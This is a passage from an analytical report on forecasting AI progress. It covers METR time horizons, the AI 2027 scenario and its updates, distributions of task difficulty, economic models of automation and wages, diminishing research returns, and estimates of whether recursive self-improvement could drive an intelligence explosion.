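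Repeated runs provide stronger evidence against a constant chance of failure within each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, each run six times, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, all six would have succeeded on only 1.6% of the tasks.

Ord's curve can still describe the average success rate if the time a task takes a human is roughly proportional to the number of separate challenges in it. Suppose tasks draw their challenges at random from a large pool, and a model can handle 98% of the pool. It will complete about half of the tasks that contain 34 challenges. It will fail the others however often it tries, because each contains something it can't do. GPT-5's mixed results suggest that some challenges are near the limit of a model's ability, where another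 attempt or longer reasoning helps.

On this account, horizons double whenever the share of challenges a model can't handle halves. More training on relevant examples would reduce this share, and since developers have increased such training exponentially, horizons would have grown exponentially over time. But a model trained only on software would not improve much at medicine or negotiation. Growth would also slow if developers could no longer increase relevant training so fast. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows little sign of a slowdown yet.

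### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Going from a ten-minute task to a day's work requires many new skills, such as making a plan and recovering when it fails, but a person who can complete a one-year project needs few new skills to complete a two-year one. If each doubling of length requires fewer new skills than the last, a finite set of skills is enough for a task of any length. If a model steadily acquired those skills, the length of task it could finish would grow faster than exponentially and eventually become infinite.

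Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their coauthors used this argument in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that they published in April 2025. In one version of the underlying forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

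The imaginary text of facts from earlier in the report shows how a finite body of knowledge could produce such growth. Suppose each step of a task requires one fact, drawn with the same frequencies as in that text, and the model fails the task if it doesn't know any one of these facts. The table gives the length, in steps, of the tasks that the model finishes half the time.

| Statements read | Infinitely many facts | One million facts |
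|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10^7 | 16 | 43 |
| 10^8 | 25 | About 350 |
| 10^9 | 40 | About 1.2 million |

If the stock of facts is infinite, each tenfold increase in reading makes the tasks a learner can finish about 1.6 times longer. With a finite stock, the length rises sharply as the learner runs out of unknown facts. Exhausting a domain therefore makes very long tasks possible, even though it ends progress on a test of single facts. In practice, careless mistakes and ambiguous instructions would stop the length from growing indefinitely.

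The argument doesn't show when the faster growth should begin. In June 2025, a LessWrong user called titotal objected that a curve like the one in AI 2027 reaches infinity on nearly the same date whatever horizon it starts from. In the example, the 40 months are the same whether a model starts at one second or one day, which is hard to believe.

The data don't yet show this kind of acceleration. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have grown faster since then, but a one-time increase in the growth rate, perhaps caused by more reinforcement learning, would also explain that. If doubling times had started shrinking from four months in January 2024, they would have reached about half a month by November 2026, but the reported figure was 3.6 months. The shrinking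 could still have begun later or been more gradual.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has fared

AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress in its first year. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, a user replying to tdo noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

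Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have also come to rely less on time horizons, and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names two "huge weaknesses" of forecasts based on time horizons: it is unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would let AI replace a company's software engineers, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's own estimate of the required 80% horizon had dropped from three years to one in April.

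METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. This makes the scenario's dates look less far-fetched than they did in 2025, but it doesn't show that the argument about horizons is right, since research can accelerate without an infinite horizon.

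### Whether longer tasks need new knowledge

Cotra offers another reason to think that a finite horizon might be enough. Teams routinely divide projects that take years into pieces of a few weeks, although nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. If long projects can always be divided this way, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces.

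Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be impossible to divide. Still, Cotra expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents can cheaply keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep.

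The opposing view is that longer projects require different skills, not just more of the same ones. Someone who leads a research programme has to choose a question worth years of effort and recognise when an approach is failing after months of work. Few written records show how people do this, and reinforcement learning has trouble teaching it because the results arrive so late. The weak scores on METR's judgement tasks fit this view, as does METR's finding that Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

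But these results don't show that the missing skills are endless. Good research judgement may be one more skill in a finite set, and a model that learned it on three-month projects might be able to use it on three-year ones. Researchers could compare the two views by giving AI agents long projects of different lengths, some with an expert's plan and others with only the goal. If the agents finish the planned projects regardless of length but fail the others, they lack planning skills that further training might supply. If they fail more often as the planned projects get longer, either their errors are accumulating or long projects require knowledge that even an expert's plan leaves out.

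## Combining domains into a forecast of overall capability

A total score across many tasks is a sum of logistic curves. If every task has a ceiling of 1 and a slope of k, a small rise in capability improves the score on a task at a rate of

k × P × (1 − P)

per unit of capability, where P is the present chance of success. With a slope of 1, the rate is 0.25 for a task at the model's own level and less than 0.01 for a task five units easier or harder. Tasks near the model's present level therefore produce almost all of the growth in the total. Easy tasks have stopped contributing, and very hard ones haven't started.

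To predict the total, a forecaster has to know how many tasks lie at each level beyond the present one. Statisticians call this part of a distribution its tail.

### Three tails

Suppose capability rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, and a model solves a task as soon as its capability x passes the task's difficulty. Three simple formulas for the share of tasks still unsolved are

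- bounded: (1 − x/10)²
- exponential: 0.8^x
- Pareto: (8 / (8 + x))²

The table gives the share solved.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Bounded | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 47% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% | 56% |
| 6 | 84% | 74% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% | 92% |

In the bounded case, there is a hardest task, and gains end once models can solve it. Each step lets models solve a growing share of the remaining unsolved tasks, from 19% in the first step to 31% in the fifth and all of them in the tenth. In the exponential case, the share is 20% at every step. In the Pareto case, it falls from 21% in the first step to 15% in the fifth and 7% in the twentieth, but never reaches zero.

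Whether a domain is bounded is a separate question from whether its distribution of difficulty is bounded. Chess is a bounded domain, for example, but perfect play is out of reach, so a forecaster might do better to treat its difficulty as having no upper limit.

After three tenfold increases, the three curves are still within four percentage points of one another. A test would need about 3,500 questions to separate the exponential curve from the Pareto curve by two standard errors at that point, even if the forecaster already knew the formulas. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the constants from the same scores, and slightly different constants would hide most of the difference.

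Real tasks also go from unsolved to solved gradually, so the bounded curve has no sharp end. If each task has a slope of 1, the score after ten steps is 98.4%, not 100%, and the failure rate then falls exponentially. Present scores are therefore weak evidence of whether gains will end after ten steps or continue beyond twenty.

### What happens when domains are added together

Combining domains can itself produce a slowdown. Suppose half of all tasks belong to a domain where each step solves 40% of the remaining tasks, and half to a domain where each step solves 5%. Across both domains, the first step solves 22.5% of the remaining tasks, the sixth solves 8%, and the eleventh solves 5%. The overall rate falls, even though the rate within each domain is constant, because a growing share of the remaining tasks comes from the slow domain.

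If the rates of progress in many domains follow a gamma distribution (a common skewed bell curve) with a suitable mean and spread, the average over all the domains is exactly (8 / (8 + x))², which is a Pareto tail. A forecaster who sees overall progress slow in this way should look at the domains separately before concluding that scaling has become less effective.

The total also depends on how the forecaster combines the tasks. An average suits someone who can use partial results. Someone who wants to hand over whole jobs made up of many tasks needs the probability that every task succeeds, which stays low for longer than the average and then rises faster.

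### Task complexity and wages

Economists have studied the same question about tails because it affects what human work will be worth. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to perform them. In their model, an automation index rises exponentially, and machines can do every task below it. The tasks are complements, meaning more of one can't easily make up for less of another.

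Wages then depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and computers. Human labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the automated share of tasks. In their simulations, K/L starts at 4.6. If it stayed there, labour would lose its advantage once machines could do 82% of tasks, well before they could do everything.

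Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Distribution of complexity | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it |
| Bounded | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Bounded | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
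| Mixture of the two | Many tasks soon, the rest slowly | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

They call the unlimited distribution Pareto because they measure complexity in compute. This section measures complexity in tenfold increases in compute, which makes the same distribution the exponential tail. A forecaster could confuse it with the Pareto tail in the first table, which leaves far more very hard tasks.

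An endless supply of hard tasks doesn't guarantee high wages in this model. With the simulations' other settings unchanged, wages stop growing and fall to the return on capital if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9%, faster automation raises wage growth. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital however task difficulty is distributed.

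The argument for a bound is that human brains have finite computing power, so the tasks people can do must have a maximum complexity. This is reasonable for human jobs, but it doesn't establish a limit on AI, because a model that could do every human task might still improve at problems no person can solve.

### The gap between some tasks and all tasks

In a 2023 report, the researcher Tom Davidson modelled how much more compute AI needs to perform all cognitive tasks than to perform a fifth of them. This gap largely determines how suddenly AI could take over human work. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from a fifth of the tasks to all of them, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

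The width of the gap depends heavily on the tail. In the bounded example, going from 20% to 100% takes about nine tenfold increases in compute. With the other two tails, no amount of compute reaches 100%. Going from 20% to 99% takes about 20 tenfold increases with the exponential tail and 71 with the Pareto tail, compared with eight in the bounded case. A forecaster who gives a finite time for full automation, as Davidson does, has to assume that the difficulty of human tasks is bounded, or stop counting at some point.

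The time also depends on the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in methods. At 12-fold a year, a rate based on Epoch AI's estimates, effective compute would grow tenfold about three times in 2.9 years. Davidson expected AI to speed up its own development during this period, so the median gap would have to be wider than three tenfold increases.

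### Why research gets harder

Samuel Kortum's 1997 economic model addresses how much research each further improvement takes. In the model, researchers find new techniques by drawing at random from a distribution of possible ones, and only a technique better than the best so far counts as progress. After n draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. It is 10% after 9 draws and 0.1% after 999. Research effort must therefore grow exponentially to keep producing records at a steady rate.

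The tail of the distribution of technique quality determines how much each new record improves on the last. If quality is bounded, the records approach a maximum. With an exponential tail, every tenfold increase in draws adds about the same amount to the quality of the best technique. With a Pareto tail, every tenfold increase multiplies that quality by a constant factor. Kortum showed that a Pareto tail can explain how productivity grows at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows exponentially.

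Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

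Both sides of the scaling debate can cite the chip result. Each doubling of chip density took more work than the last, but companies hired enough researchers to keep density doubling for decades. Diminishing returns slow progress only when effort grows too slowly to offset them. AI research might be unusual because better models can do some of the extra work.

### Small returns and impressive results

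Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that scaling compute brings poor returns. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord says anyone would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources, and he compares such scaling to brute force, where a program tries every possibility in turn.

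Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. The possible benefits were enormous, and companies had spent so little on training that they could increase their spending thousands of times over. Progress over time can therefore be impressive even when progress per unit of compute is poor.

The figure of a million depends on which measure of loss is used. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.53, because 1.82 of it is irreducible. Halving the reducible part takes only about 50 times as much compute. Neither number measures how many new tasks a model will be able to do.

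Compute also explains less of the recent progress than Ord's comparison of GPT models might suggest. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, 47 times Ord's figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is a smaller increase than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet GPT-4 struggled with competition mathematics and GPT-6 Astra has solved open problems in mathematics. Better training text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must account for much of the difference.

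Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three each year without changing how steeply it rises. This may be right about ordinary improvements in pretraining, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because reinforcement learning changed what models learn from.

### Whether small gains in hard domains are worth more

Ord also points out that the money a model earns may rise much faster than its technical scores. Solving one more task in a thousand barely raises a model's average score, but that task might be a valuable one, such as finding a fault in an aircraft design.

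Whether this makes up for diminishing returns depends on how fast value rises with difficulty. With the exponential tail, each step in compute leads to 0.8 times as many newly solved tasks as the step before. If a task one unit harder is worth 1.5 times as much, the new tasks in each step are worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much in total as those in the previous step, even though there are fewer of them.

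But if the price of compute stays the same, each step also costs ten times as much as the last. Suppose the first costs $1 million and produces $10 billion of value. The fifth costs $10 billion and produces $20.7 billion, so it is still profitable. The sixth costs $100 billion and produces $24.9 billion, so scaling would stop being profitable after five steps even though nothing about the technology had changed.

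For returns to rise as fast as costs, each additional unit of difficulty would have to multiply a task's value by 12.5. This may be true of some tasks. For example, a cure for a common disease is worth far more than a slightly better summary of the research on it. Value is much less likely to rise this fast across most domains, so the reply supports further scaling only up to some level of spending, which a forecaster has to estimate.

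### Claims that scaling has met its limits

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years. Its third report came out in November 2026. In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) describes the panel's argument that developers have little good unused data left and that training the leading models has become too expensive. The panel therefore expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and giving models longer to think.

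The headline is stronger than the report, whose claim is about improving models by training them with more data and compute. Letting a model reason for longer also uses more compute, so anyone who counts that as scaling will see the same change as a shift from one kind of scaling to another. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026), the panel also writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five.

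The concern about data has some support, since developers could exhaust the public stock of human text around 2028. The evidence on compute is mixed. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If the largest training run used 1% of the available computing power today and both rates continued, the largest run would need all of the available power in about eight and a half years.

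If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, it takes 1.6 years to increase tenfold. If growth slows to the pace of chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years, so gains will continue but take about 60% longer.

The panel remarked that "AI is not yet paying its way", and this may matter more than either shortage. In the example with rising costs, scaling ended because the next step would have cost more than it returned. Investors could stop funding scaling for the same reason long before developers run out of chips or reach physical limits.

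### Whether AI can keep up its own progress

Some people expect AI to overcome diminishing returns by doing the research itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at designing machines would design even better ones, leading "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion. That outcome depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I², it becomes infinite at a finite date. If the rate is proportional to I, growth is exponential. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, considers a third possibility, in which designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess and the rate is proportional only to log(I). Intelligence after time T is then roughly T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth.

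Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues from current data that the loop is far too weak to run away, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The estimate uses a model from Wu (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which the outcome depends on the product of the strengths of all the links in the loop. One link might be the effect of better AI on the speed of research, and another the effect of faster research on AI. Wu also finds that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

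A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can still add to progress. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of g%, which leads to another of g²%, and so on. If g is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − g) times the original. If g is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A loop that would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach a g of 1 has a g of 0.1 to 0.2, so the feedback would add 11% to 25% to progress. At a g of 0.5, it would double progress.

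METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a stronger effect than that. If the company's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a g of about 0.44. The comparison is rough because a faster pace at one moment doesn't show how the pace will change as AI improves. Salvaggio (2026) also writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the METR report shortly before going public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Still, METR's estimate is more recent than Naam's article and is a reason to think the loop may be stronger than Naam calculated.

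All such results are sensitive to their assumptions. In *RSI Simulator* (2026), Robinson presents a game based on Wu's model and warns that these models "depend heavily on their parameterization". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord adds that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each loop takes quickly approaches zero. If each new generation of models takes at least a month to train and test, a year allows at most 12 generations, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers a neglected possibility.

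Direct tests of how well models do AI research give mixed support to Naam. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks. Each task gave the model a working solution to improve, and its score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks.

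Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible result, but no model can reach zero loss on ordinary text. For the billion-parameter model in the earlier scaling table, reaching the lowest achievable loss would close only 28% of the distance to zero. If the pretraining tasks use zero loss as the standard, a score of 6.2% could be more than a fifth of what is achievable. The benchmark shows that models can't yet do this research reliably, but it probably makes them look further from the limit than they are.

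### Forecasts of continued gains

People at the leading companies mostly expect progress to continue or speed up. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Scaling laws can't test this prediction, because they describe what happens when methods stay the same. OpenAI benefits if investors believe the prediction, so it needs support from results outsiders can check, such as better scores on pretraining tasks.

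The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities that people have, and that this makes them less productive. His forecast therefore requires someone to fix a weakness that scaling hasn't fixed so far. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Naam has doubts about a runaway, but he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

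In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) doubts that the argument over an explosion is the right one to have. Introducing Naam's article, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would soon be so in most, with or without an explosion. He has a point for many decisions, such as a hospital's choice of software for next year. But how AI capability grows in the long run matters to someone deciding whether to build power stations for data centres that will open in ten years.

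### A checklist applied to two domains

The steps in this report lead to very different forecasts for a licensing exam with a fixed syllabus and for a list of open mathematics problems like the 4,000 OpenAI gave its model.

| Question | Licensing exam | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Is the domain bounded? | Yes | No, mathematicians can always add problems |
| How high can the score go? | About 97%, if 3% of the official answers are wrong | Unknown, since some problems may have no proof either way |
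| Where can a model learn more? | From existing text | From its own attempts, if a computer checks them |
| How is difficulty spread? | Narrowly | Widely, with an unknown tail |
| What would a flat score mean? | Probably that models have reached the ceiling | Probably that the next problems are much harder |
| What would further gains be worth? | Fewer mistakes in long pieces of work | Possibly a great deal for a single problem |

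Suppose a model now scores 80% on the exam, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to its log-odds on the sound questions. On the open problems, the forecast starts from the 9% on which OpenAI's model made progress. Under the two spreads of difficulty considered earlier for that list, the next unit of capability would solve 6% to 13% of the remaining problems, and the forecast assumes that this rate continues. The table shows the scores after three years at three rates of growth.

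| Yearly growth | Tenfold increases in three years | Exam | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as in chip sales | 1.2 | 95% | 16–23% |
| 4.3-fold, as in training compute | 1.9 | 96.5% | 19–30% |
| 12-fold, including better methods | 3.2 | 97% | 26–42% |

The exam forecast hardly depends on the growth rate, because the ceiling is so close. An error in the estimated ceiling would matter more, so the forecaster should use the available time to check the official answers. Although the score has little room to rise, someone who relies on the model for long pieces of work would notice a large change. In the middle row, its error rate on sound questions falls from about 18% to 0.5%, so it can answer about 40 times as many questions in a row without a mistake.

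The forecast for the open problems runs from 16% to 42%, and most of that range comes from the spread of difficulty and the effect of better methods. The choice between an exponential and a Pareto tail makes little difference over three years, though it would be the largest factor in a thirty-year forecast. A percentage understates progress in an unbounded domain because the list can grow while models work through it. Forecasting the number of problems solved is safer, and gives a range of about 630 to 1,690 of the original 4,000.

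If an index gave the two tests equal weight, its score would rise from about 45% now to between 55% and 70% in three years. After that, the exam could add at most one more percentage point, and any further rise would have to come from the mathematics test.
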